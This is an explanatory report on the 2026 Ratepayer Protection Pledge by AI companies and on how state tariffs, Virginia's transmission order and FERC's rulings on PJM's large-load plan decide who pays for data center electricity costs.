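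| If a project fails | Sign long-term contracts so that other customers don't pay | Pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not" |
| Rates | Work with regulators to protect households and ideally lower their prices | Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states |
| Leased capacity | Included | No clause |
| Backup generators | Use noncritical ones in emergencies, at new and existing sites | Make them available "whenever possible" at times of scarcity |
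| Curtailment | Allow it at new sites, voluntarily | No clause |
| Water | Be "water positive" and avoid local harm | No clause |
| Noise and traffic | Follow best practices | No clause |
| Community programs | AI education | Local hiring and job training |
| Faster grid connections | Federal government supports them | No clause |

Small differences in wording may mean little, because Politico paraphrased most of the draft. Some clauses may also have already been dropped when Politico published its report, since a White House official called the draft outdated at the time.

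The Pledge requires companies to use "new or otherwise additive power plants" but doesn't define "additive". The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* suggests that a restarted nuclear plant, or an older contract with a plant still under construction, might qualify. Like the draft's clause, the requirement has no deadline, although higher prices before a plant opened would break the Pledge's general promise to protect consumers.

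"Power delivery" is broader than transmission and could include local distribution lines. The Pledge specifically includes network upgrades, but it does not define what costs are "adequate" when several data centers need the same line.

The promise to pay for unused power, a take-or-pay commitment, is clearer than anything in the reported draft, but it applies to whatever rates the companies negotiate. A company that negotiated a minimum payment of 80 percent and then abandoned its data center would arguably keep this commitment while leaving other customers to cover the rest. The Pledge also drops the reference to long-term contracts, so a company could pay in full for a few years and leave before the utility had recovered its costs.

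The Pledge's general promise on prices covers "American consumers" wherever they live, while the draft's covered only people in jurisdictions where data centers operated. The Pledge provides no way to measure whether a data center has raised consumers' bills.

The phrase "whenever possible" lets companies decide how much backup power to offer, and the White House fact sheet omits it. "Scarcity" may start before an official emergency, when federal air pollution rules still limit how many hours most generators can run.

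Companies made individual promises on some of the missing subjects. At the signing, Gwynne Shotwell of xAI promised water recycling plants that would protect about 4.7 billion gallons a year in the aquifer under Memphis. Ruth Porat of Google said her company moved computing work elsewhere during extreme weather to free up power for the community. The Pledge did not require the other signers to do either.

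The lack of a clause on leased capacity could matter most for OpenAI. The Pledge uses the phrase "their data centers", which may or may not include buildings that belong to someone else. Power Magazine reports that other companies are developing sites for OpenAI in Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas. Some of those sites already have special rates or privately funded power supplies, but the Pledge doesn't clearly make OpenAI responsible for them.

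### Proclamation 11014

Trump also signed Proclamation 11014, which the Federal Register published on March 9. Most of it explains why the country needs data centers and why companies should pay for their power. Only two short clauses follow the words "do hereby proclaim". The first declares that the Pledge and its commitments "effectuate", or carry out, "the national policy of the United States". The second states that seven leading technology companies, which it does not name, have accepted the Pledge's terms.

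A proclamation can create legal duties if a statute gives the president that power, as some trade laws do for tariffs. In this one, the White House cites the Constitution and the laws in general but no particular statute. There is no penalty for breaking the Pledge, no monitor and no duty to report, and the proclamation doesn't direct any agency to act. The introduction says that companies "guarantee" that data centers will not increase household electricity costs. That word is stronger than any in the Pledge itself, but it doesn't give a household the right to sue over a higher bill.

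The proclamation may still have some practical use. For example, a lawyer for consumers could cite it as declared national policy when arguing against a utility's rates. Perkins Coie expected the Pledge to become a benchmark in disputes over costs, even for companies that hadn't signed it. Making the promises binding would take contracts, regulators' orders or new laws. Later in March the White House recommended that Congress write the Pledge into law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

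### The case for the Pledge

Officials argued that the companies had good reasons to keep their word. A senior White House official told E&E News that large data centers need many government approvals, so the administration was "not worried about people going rogue". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the companies had made themselves accountable to Trump and to the public by signing. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, contrasted the Pledge with the ban on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted, which Sacks said would stop economic growth and take away construction workers' wage increases.

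The companies could also afford it. Ryan Wiser, lead author of the Berkeley Lab regression on electricity prices, said at a seminar that week that earlier large customers had all lacked the resources and profit margins to pay their own way.

Several companies cited savings for other customers. Porat said that Google's investment in Arkansas would contribute more than $1 billion to reducing customers' electricity costs. Dina Powell McCormick of Meta estimated savings of $650 million over 15 years for Louisiana. That is about $43 million a year, or roughly $9 for each of the state's 4.6 million residents. The companies announced their own figures without showing what bills would otherwise have been.

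The Edison Electric Institute said the Pledge would help ensure that data centers paid their fair share (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*). Peskoe gave less weight to this endorsement because he thought the utilities wanted to placate Trump. He told Inside Climate News that utilities generally dislike data centers that generate their own power, because utilities make money from grid upgrades.

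### The first criticisms

Some critics thought the Pledge would change little because companies were already doing what it asked. A week earlier, Brian Janous, Microsoft's former head of energy, had called such promises "meaningless" because data centers had "been paying their own way from day one", Latitude Media reported. The senior White House official partly agreed, describing the Pledge as "formalizing" practices that companies were already adopting.

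Evidence from PJM contradicts Janous. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists used PJM's 2025 spending plan to estimate that customers in seven PJM states would pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions that served data centers, including $1.4 billion in Virginia. If the companies took over costs like these, the second commitment would be a substantial change.

Other critics doubted that anyone could hold companies to the text. Power Magazine noted that it lacked independent audits, penalties and an agreed way to calculate what companies owed. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, said that without binding contracts or rates it was "basically a big press event".

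The Pledge also did not make clear which data centers it covered. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that the Pledge could mean restoring customers to the position they would have been in without the data center boom, or it could exempt existing sites completely, with many options in between. The text supports both readings, since the introduction mentions all the energy needed for "building and operating data centers", but the specific commitments refer to "new energy demands" and "new" upgrades.

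In PJM's capacity market, the answer matters most for unfinished projects, which accounted for nearly all of the cost the market monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction. For transmission, the answer matters more for older sites, because a promise limited to new upgrades would leave other customers paying for upgrades utilities had already made.

Environmental groups objected to the lack of protections for air and water. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club called the Pledge a "pinky promise" and wanted companies to support cleaner power before state regulators. Because the Pledge sets no conditions on the type of generation, a company can satisfy it with gas plants. If many companies build gas plants at once, they can also push up the price of fuel and turbines, so a household's bill could rise even if every signer paid for its own plant.

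Trump acknowledged at the signing that lower bills would "take a little while". PJM had already set its capacity prices through May 2028. Its market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Inside Climate News that customers there would therefore have to wait at least about two years for any effect, even if companies, utilities and regulators all carried out the Pledge immediately.

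## Who could make the promises binding: state regulators and contracts, from March 2026

A regulated utility has to charge the price in a tariff or contract that the state allows, so a company that signed the Pledge can't start paying more for electricity on its own. The promise affects bills only once a utility signs new terms or a state commission approves new rates. The day after the signing, NARUC (2026), the national association of state utility regulators, thanked the president for his efforts and for recognizing that setting those terms is the states' responsibility.

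According to the Kleinman Center, Ari Peskoe argued that the Pledge "does nothing to help consumers" because states control electricity rates. He also doubted that utilities would act on their own. He told Inside Climate News that utilities don't charge data centers the full cost of grid upgrades because they want to attract data centers and profit from the growth. States can have a similar motive, since a strict tariff may push a data center, with its jobs and tax payments, to a neighboring state.

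Stricter wording might not have helped much. Amanda Garcia, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, pointed out that hundreds of state and local officials decide where data centers go, where their power comes from and who pays for it.

The Regulatory Assistance Project called the Pledge a "constructive signpost" but expected the companies to have trouble keeping it. It wants every state to do its own analysis because the risks differ from state to state. In PJM states such as Ohio and New Jersey, regulators have to examine how utilities buy power for customers who haven't chosen a supplier, since those purchases determine when a high capacity price reaches customers' bills. In states where utilities own their power plants, a bigger worry is that they will build for demand that never comes.

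### How a large-load tariff works

The states' main tool is the large-load tariff. A utility could put the same protections in a private contract with each customer, but a tariff is public and applies to everyone who qualifies, as the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?* explains. The table compares two large-load tariffs, using AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* and the Virginia State Corporation Commission's 2025 final order on Dominion's rates.

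| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more | Sites of 25 MW or more with a load factor of at least 75 percent |
| Start date | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Contract length | Up to four years of growth, plus eight years | 14 years, including up to four years of growth |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85 percent of reserved capacity | 85 percent for transmission and distribution, 60 percent for generation |
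| Collateral | Half of all minimum payments over the contract, or none for companies with strong credit and enough cash | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70 percent for good credit |
| Leaving early | Three years of minimum payments, and only after five years at full size | All remaining minimum payments |

The size threshold determines which customers fall under the tariff. AEP Ohio adds up all the new buildings at one location, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by dividing a campus into 24 MW pieces. Dominion's class also depends on load factor, which is a site's average use divided by its peak use. A factory that closes at night might have a load factor of 40 percent. Data centers run around the clock, so theirs is much higher.

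AEP Ohio's tariff specifically names data centers, and opponents have challenged it in court. In March 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court was preparing to consider whether the tariff is discriminatory pricing, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). The institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the tariff will harm Ohio's economy and still leave households paying for infrastructure. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, filed a brief defending the tariff, according to the Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). Virginia's new customer class may be easier to defend because the state's commission justified it by the costs its members cause and how they use power.

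A long contract gives the utility time to recover what it has spent. Both tariffs let a data center increase its reserved capacity over several years, because few sites install all their servers at once. In Ohio, the customer must reserve at least half of its final capacity in the first year and 90 percent by the fourth.

AEP Ohio's take-or-pay minimum of 85 percent applies in full only to large sites. Under the utility's formula, a 30 MW data center must pay for at least 19.25 MW, or 64 percent, and the share reaches 85 percent at about 117 MW. The older tariff had a 65 percent minimum, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center* (2025), so the change matters mostly for large sites. Under a second rule, customers must also pay for at least 85 percent of their highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months, which raises the minimum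 for those that have already used a lot of power.

Collateral is cash, a bank's letter of credit or another company's guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer stops paying. An exit fee applies to a customer that can pay but wants to leave. AEP Ohio's fee is three years of minimum payments. A customer can leave no earlier than five years into the eight-year period, when it has three years left, so it saves nothing by leaving. Before service begins, a customer that cancels or delays by more than a year has to reimburse all the construction costs.

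Some customers will have reserved more capacity than they need. AEP Ohio lets them ask to transfer up to a quarter of it to another data center, which must sign its own contract and post its own collateral. Neither company may pay the other for the capacity itself, so developers can't profit by reserving capacity and reselling it.

Finally, a tariff can put very large customers in a class of their own. Utilities divide their costs among classes, and a shared class can hide the cost of serving one kind of customer. In Dominion's cost study, separating the new class from other large customers showed that it had provided a return of 6.28 percent on the investment used to serve it, while the customers remaining in the old class had provided 20.75 percent. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. Only outdoor lighting had lower returns than the new class.

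Those percentages suggest that data centers had been contributing much less than other customers in the same class. But they depend on Dominion's method of dividing costs, which Virginia's commission no longer trusts for a system whose growth comes from data centers. The commission told Dominion to develop three alternatives for its next rate review.

### What an 85 percent minimum leaves uncovered

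Suppose a data center reserves 500 MW from a utility that charges $15 a month for each kilowatt of demand. This charge pays for plants and lines, and the customer pays separately for fuel. The tariff has an 85 percent minimum. The company's plans change, and the site uses only 200 MW.

| Basis for the bill | Demand billed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | 200 MW | $36 million |
| 85 percent minimum | 425 MW | $76.5 million |
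| Full reservation | 500 MW | $90 million |

The company pays $76.5 million. If the utility built for the whole 500 MW and needs $90 million a year to recover the cost, it is $13.5 million short. Without a minimum, it would be $54 million short.

The utility's shareholders bear the $13.5 million at first, because rates usually stay fixed between rate cases. In the next rate case, the utility can ask to recover the shortfall from customers. If the commission agrees and a million households cover all of it, each pays $13.50 a year. The commission could instead recover the cost only from the data center class or leave it with the shareholders. The shortfall shrinks if the utility can sell some of the idle power.

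Dominion's lower minimum for generation would leave a larger shortfall. If $8 of the $15 pays for generation and $7 for the grid, the minimum would be $10.75 per kilowatt, or $64.5 million a year, leaving a shortfall of $25.5 million. The commission presumably accepted a lower minimum for generation because Dominion can use a power plant to serve other customers, while a substation beside an idle data center has few other uses.

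Some utilities charge more upfront to cover such gaps. Evergy's tariff in Kansas includes a 10 percent "adder" to protect other customers from unexpected costs, according to Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*. A 10 percent adder on the whole $76.5 million would bring in $7.65 million, more than half of the $13.5 million.

A bankruptcy is much more expensive. If the company fails four years into a 14-year contract, it still owes ten years of minimum payments, or $765 million. In bankruptcy, a company can usually abandon a contract like this one. The utility can then claim its losses, but as an unsecured creditor it may recover only a small part of them. The exit fee doesn't help, because it is another debt the company can't pay.

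That leaves only the collateral. Under Dominion's terms, the company would have posted $750 million at the start. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of that amount each year, so after four years it holds about $536 million, which leaves $229 million uncovered. A company with excellent credit could have posted 70 percent less, in which case Dominion holds only $161 million and $604 million is uncovered. Other customers could end up paying much of the uncovered amount unless Dominion finds a new user for the capacity.

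AEP Ohio would have required about $415 million in collateral at signing on the same charges, assuming four years of the slowest growth it allows. It requires none from a company with high credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. These discounts are reasonable because such companies rarely fail, but they leave other customers most exposed if one does. A data center's legal owner may be a small subsidiary of a much richer company. AEP Ohio counts the parent company's finances only if the parent also signs the contract, which makes the parent responsible for the debt.

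### Costs that the contract terms don't divide

Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees make a data center more likely to pay the rate it agreed to, but they don't ensure that the rate is high enough. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project told Utility Dive that many states had approved these safeguards but had not yet started the harder job of dividing costs among customer classes. Other customers' rates could still rise if commissions divided those costs badly.

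Virginia began to address who pays for transmission in 2026. Dominion had been spreading the cost of new transmission projects across all its customer classes, including households, according to news coverage collected by the Office of the Governor of Virginia. The commission's staff, among others, wanted a "but-for" test, which charges a customer for a line the utility would not have needed without that customer. In May, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed legislation directing regulators to assign electricity costs to data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Governor Signs Dominion-Backed Bills*. The commission then ordered data centers to pay for new transmission built for them, as Fox 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure* reports. The announcement did not estimate household savings.

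The order is a big step toward the Pledge's second commitment, and it binds companies that never signed. But the free-market R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump's AI ratepayer protection* points out that regulators gave up the but-for test for large transmission projects two decades ago, because one line can benefit thousands or millions of customers. The federal standard is now that each group's share of the cost should be "roughly commensurate" with its benefits. R Street thinks direct billing can work for local upgrades that mainly benefit data centers.

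For bigger regional transmission lines, Virginia can correct only how its own utilities split their share of the cost among their customers. Its order does not help Marylanders who pay for lines that serve Virginia's data centers.

Some large customers can also avoid Dominion's standard rate for generation by paying wholesale market prices instead. If the market price stays below the standard rate for a long time, those customers pay less than their share, and others have an incentive to join them. Dominion and the commission's staff agreed that this could shift costs to other customers once the group's demand exceeded the amount Dominion buys in the market anyway. The commission set no explicit cap on enrollment, but it told Dominion to keep the group below that level and report its size every year.

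### The spread of tariffs and Oregon's law

By September 2026, 25 states had approved at least one large-load tariff and another seven had proposals pending, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026). The Smart Electric Power Alliance's broader count, which includes proposals and service rules, reached 104 in 37 states at the end of June. It was 77 three months earlier, when the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (2026) listed 51 as approved. In August, the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission compared tariffs and laws across the country in its *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026).

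The totals are a poor measure of how strong the rules are. The institute's list of tariffs includes a decision allowing Alabama Power to require special contracts for customers above 30 MW, and a general Mississippi rule on special contracts. Martin and Peskoe criticized such contracts because the public often can't see the terms. Idaho's entry is a tariff for speculative customers such as cryptocurrency miners.

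Early evidence from Ohio is encouraging in that projected data center demand has fallen. AEP Ohio had requests for about 30,000 MW of new data center capacity. After the tariff took effect, the utility cut its forecast to 13,000 MW, Utility Dive reported, and manufacturers in the state said even that was too high. Projected demand later fell to about 5,700 MW after developers had to make financial commitments, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. That is still more than half the recent peak demand of all Ohio customers, by the utility's figures.

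A smaller forecast can help households well beyond AEP Ohio's territory, because PJM uses the utility's figures in the forecast for its capacity auctions. But the drop doesn't show whether the remaining data centers will cover their costs, which will take years of bills and rate cases to determine.

A tariff covers only one utility's customers, and a commission can weaken it later. Oregon's legislature set a statewide minimum in 2025 with the POWER Act. The law applies to customers that use 20 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. They must commit to buying power from a state-regulated utility for at least ten years and pay for any additional infrastructure their operations need.

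Even after a law passes, a commission has to turn it into prices. In May 2026 Oregon's commission approved, with changes, a separate class for large customers of Portland General Electric. A similar proposal from PacifiCorp, the state's other big private utility, was still pending in September, more than a year after the law passed.

State legislatures had considered more than 150 bills on data centers' energy use by May, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026). Many such bills fail or pass in weaker form. Georgia's legislature did not pass its bill to keep data center costs off other customers' bills. Texas made large customers pay connection costs in Senate Bill 6 but rejected separate tariffs for them.

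### Whether the Pledge helps regulators

The Pledge's framework largely matches tariffs utilities had already adopted or proposed, according to Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising even as utilities join Trump's AI ratepayer*. The Pledge's defenders can still argue that a public promise makes such tariffs easier to pass.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, make the political version of this argument. Officials who want data centers had been reluctant to impose costs on them. Once the largest companies agree in public to pay, those officials can support strict rates without seeming hostile to AI. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says the views are the authors' own.)

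The argument also applies in a rate case, where Perkins Coie expected the Pledge to become a benchmark. In the White House text, each signer agrees to negotiate separate rates "wherever they build data centers". A signer whose lawyer opposed a separate rate class would have to explain that position in public.

Ohio shows why this could be useful. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the settlement that produced AEP Ohio's tariff, and their alternative would have shifted more costs to households. The Consumers' Counsel opposed the companies in that case, and they might describe their proposal differently. They also took that position before signing the Pledge, so the best test of the Pledge's influence would be whether they argue differently in later cases.

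The White House has responded to doubts about enforcement by recruiting more signers. It argues that the Pledge now has commitments from all the regulators, buyers and sellers who set power prices. It counts state governors as the regulators, but commissions approve the rates. A governor's support still has some value, particularly where the governor appoints the commissioners.

Some supporters prefer the Pledge because it is voluntary. In *TPA Welcomes Trump's Tech Energy Pledge, Warns Against Mandates and Unequal Treatment* (2026), Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, called that "a welcome and sensible approach" and valued the flexibility it left to companies. Flexibility is useful because a company can choose the cheapest way to get power at each site, but it also lets the company choose how much protection other customers get, unless a regulator steps in.

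Klaus and MacCarthy want legislatures to set the policy and direct commissions to carry it out. They note that states have so far put only parts of the Pledge into law or regulation. They suggest that NARUC or an independent body write a model tariff so that each commission doesn't have to start from scratch. Pennsylvania's commission adopted a statewide framework of this kind in April 2026 for customers above 50 MW. The Cato Institute's *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement, Cato energy expert says* points out that a pending federal bill would require state regulators only to consider a ratepayer-protection standard.

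Pennsylvania is also trying an approach that doesn't depend on electricity rates. In June Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards under which developers would pay the full cost of new generation for their data centers. His administration wants a law that would limit the state's sales tax exemption for data centers to projects that meet the standards. The exemption could be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030-31, so companies would have a strong reason to comply.

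The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 2*, by a former Maryland utility commissioner, proposes that regulators reward utilities for getting more out of the existing grid. Utilities usually profit by building instead. The article also calls for companies to provide immediate relief. Minnesota, for example, requires data centers to contribute up to $5 million a year to energy efficiency programs.

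### State limits on self-supply

Another kind of state law limits how companies can meet the Pledge's first commitment, to "build, bring, or buy" new power. In much of the country, one utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity in its territory. A data center there can generally run generators on its own land for its own use, but it can't buy directly from a company that builds a power plant next door. R Street considers these laws the main obstacle to the Pledge, because a company willing to pay for a new plant may have to go through the utility to get the power.

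Utilities can act as a go-between. Nevada has a tariff through which large customers can pay for new clean energy projects, and Wyoming approved one in 2016 that Black Hills Energy had developed with Microsoft. Wyoming's tariff makes customers responsible for having enough capacity and paying for the grid additions they need. Companies can therefore keep the first commitment in states with utility monopolies, but the utility has a large say in how they do it.

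R Street's deeper objection is that such arrangements leave risk with the utility's other customers. If a data center deal goes wrong, lenders may see the whole utility as riskier and charge it higher interest. If a utility refinanced $20 billion of debt at a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher, it would owe an extra $50 million a year. It would try to recover that money from all its customers, and the increase would not be listed as a data center cost in any data center tariff. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO created a separate company to build generation for large customers and isolate the risk. R Street doubts that even a separate company fully protects other customers, because the parent company still backs it.

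R Street would let business customers buy electricity from competing suppliers. If a deal failed, the supplier and the data center would bear the loss, and the local utility would have no power plant costs from the deal to pass on to households. Peskoe, who disagrees with many free-market groups about regulation, also told Inside Climate News that competitive deals outside the utility could be a solution, because utilities can spread costs to their other customers.

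This would deal well with abandoned power plants, but not with rising market prices. Ohio and Pennsylvania already let customers choose their suppliers, and their households are among those most exposed to PJM's capacity auction. Until new supply arrives, a data center's demand raises the auction price whether it buys from a utility or a competitor, and a state commission can't change the auction's rules.

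## Federal regulators and the PJM grid, June to November 2026

FERC can change the rules of PJM's capacity auction and the price of interstate transmission. In October 2025, less than four months before news of the draft compact, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to act on large loads and proposed standard procedures and agreements for connecting them to the transmission grid. He also suggested that grid operators study data centers and power plants together, because a data center near a new plant may need fewer network upgrades.

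FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, FERC relied on its established authority over transmission service rather than the broad claim of federal jurisdiction in Wright's proposal. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that FERC did less than the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

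### What a show cause order requires

Section 206 of the Federal Power Act allows FERC to rewrite a grid operator's tariff, but only after finding the existing one unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. In a show cause order, FERC makes that finding provisionally and tells the operator to respond. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to defend their tariff or explain what changes would fix it. They could also propose their own changes under Section 205, and FERC would then review that proposal instead of writing one.

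According to the law firm McGuireWoods, operators could ask for a pause of up to 90 days, which probably explains why the main responses arrived in mid-November. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reported that he called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat.

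In the PJM case, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC thought studying such a customer's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days. It asked PJM to justify having no rules on hourly demand forecasts, staying connected through brief disturbances, or equipment that would let PJM disconnect a site remotely.

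FERC wrote that it found the Pledge and the states' new tariffs encouraging, but it did not treat the Pledge as creating any legal duty. It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing deals, so the reforms would mostly affect future data centers.

### The cost of network upgrades

FERC proposed two protections against cost shifting. The first would require PJM to post, in one searchable place, the total large-load demand proposed in each transmission zone, the upgrades each request made necessary and their estimated cost. State regulators had asked for this. The chair of Iowa's commission told a joint meeting of federal and state regulators that a state can't assign a cost to whoever caused it without seeing what drove it. A commission that wants to charge data centers for their own transmission, as Virginia's does, needs this information.

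The second protection was a cost recovery agreement. A data center usually gets its transmission service through a utility or another supplier. Under the agreement, that supplier would guarantee a minimum payment based on the megawatts it had requested, and post security for the payment.

Suppose a supplier requests 300 MW for a data center and the transmission charge is $40,000 per megawatt per year. The transmission owner builds upgrades expecting $12 million a year. If the data center uses only 100 MW, the supplier pays $4 million, and other transmission customers may have to cover the other $8 million. A guarantee to pay for the full 300 MW would prevent that shortfall. A state tariff may not prevent it, because it mainly protects customers of the data center's own utility. The Kansas commission told FERC that its minimum payment requirements could not protect anyone from the cost of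 regional lines built for large loads that never appeared.

On July 17, ratepayer advocates from five states told FERC that its order failed to address how PJM allocates the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The order's text supports their claim. FERC wrote that it did not intend to change existing regional methods of dividing costs, and it limited the new disclosures to upgrades from local planning. PJM would continue to divide the cost of regional lines, such as those Marylanders are paying for, as before.

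The guarantee also doesn't protect other customers if a data center opens on time and uses all 300 MW but its upgrades cost far more than $12 million a year. They still share the excess. FERC left that problem to the states, which can't solve it when customers in more than one state share the costs.

### PJM's August plan

PJM had meanwhile been working on the shortage of power plants. It forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, the American Public Power Association reported. In the spring and early summer, PJM, its market monitor and other groups put forward 24 proposals, according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026).

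PJM's members endorsed a voluntary registry that could match large loads with new generation, but the board rejected it. In a July 31 letter, PJM (2026) explained that a voluntary scheme would not give enough assurance that anyone would buy the missing capacity. Critics had raised much the same doubt about the Pledge.

On August 13 PJM asked FERC to approve a compulsory alternative, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (PJM, 2026).

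Utilities would first report every site of 50 MW or more to a registry. Sites running before June 1, 2027, would have to register by March 2027, according to PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). A site that opened after June 1 would count as a new large load, as would a smaller site that grew past the threshold after that date.

Each new large load would then need new capacity at least equal to its peak demand. Its owner could build a plant or contract with one, or PJM could cover the site through a special purchase of capacity from new plants. Even after the owner signed a contract, PJM could call on the data center to cut its power use until the plant was in service. The draft compact, as reported, did not tie a data center's opening date to its power plant's.

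Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would warn utilities to prepare when supplies ran low, then instruct them to reduce demand. Only the part of a data center's demand not backed by new capacity would be at risk of being cut. Utilities would have to cut that part before PJM called on its existing pre-emergency demand response, in which customers have agreed to use less power when asked, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

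For example, a 600 MW data center with 450 MW of new capacity would be exposed to cuts on the 150 MW left uncovered. PJM would divide each cut among utility areas in proportion to their uncovered demand. If PJM needed to cut 1,000 MW and one area had 3,000 of the region's 4,000 uncovered megawatts, that area's utility would have to cut 750 MW. State authorities and the utility would decide how, and a data center could switch to its own generators instead of shutting down.

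PJM would pay for these cuts and let states decide which customers bore the cost. PJM believed that a data center could waive the payment and that companies that had signed the Pledge had to, according to *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), a post for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group. The Pledge has no clause on curtailment, so this reading presumably rests on the general promises to protect consumers and pay the full cost of new power. It is reasonable, since other customers would otherwise pay the company for a shortage it had helped cause. A company could reply that giving up power is a service to the grid, and that it never promised to provide this service free.

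In the last step, PJM would exclude uncovered new large loads from the demand that sets the capacity price, starting with the auction for the year beginning in June 2029. In a letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) wrote that existing customers should not pay higher capacity costs caused by new large loads that bring no supply. The board had at first wanted to keep those loads in the auction. Chilsen gives the argument against doing so, which is that PJM has no reason to buy capacity for a customer it will cut off when capacity runs short.

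In the earlier example of a 1,000 MW data center, PJM's plan would have kept the capacity price at $200, instead of $300, until the data center had new capacity.

However, the exclusion covered only growth beyond the forecast PJM had used in its July 2026 auction. The data centers in that forecast, many of them unbuilt, had already helped push the price to its cap and would not have been excluded. The plan could therefore have prevented further price increases but would not have reversed earlier ones.

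### FERC's rejection

On October 9, FERC accepted the registry and the definition of a large load but rejected the cuts and the capacity requirement. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC found that the rejected parts either appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. The summary lists only the registry and the definition as accepted, so FERC seems to have rejected the change to the auction too.

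PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdiction problem by assigning each utility a number of megawatts and letting the utility and the state choose the sites. But PJM would still have decided which kind of retail customer lost power first. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on state jurisdiction.

The plan's starting date shows the discrimination problem most clearly. If two identical 100 MW data centers opened without new capacity, one in May 2027 and the other in July, they would put the same strain on the grid, but only the second would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM argued that new large loads were a distinct class because their growth was causing the shortage and they could avoid cuts by bringing new capacity. This is a serious argument, but PJM had to prove it to FERC and did not.

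PJM had also pointed to a service that FERC approved for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. Suppliers of large loads there can get power sooner if they accept interruptions until enough generation or transmission is in place. Those suppliers apparently ask for the service, whereas PJM would have imposed its version on every new large load without capacity.

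The case was an early test of the Pledge's legal usefulness. PJM cited the Pledge to support both the capacity requirement and the auction change, much as Perkins Coie had predicted parties would. This may have helped PJM argue that its terms were reasonable, since large companies had publicly accepted something similar. But Congress left authority over retail customers to the states, and a company's promise to the president can't give FERC that authority.

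The ruling left the question of cutting data centers' power largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The registry could help them by showing regulators which sites had brought capacity. The Energy Department saw another use for such records, arguing in a rare filing at FERC shortly before the ruling that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or fail can help charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

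### New filings and new kinds of service

PJM and other grid operators filed their main responses to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

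A joint review follows Wright's suggestion and could reveal pairs of plants and data centers that need fewer new lines. A year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC had considered reasonable for a large load's request. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the filings by early December.

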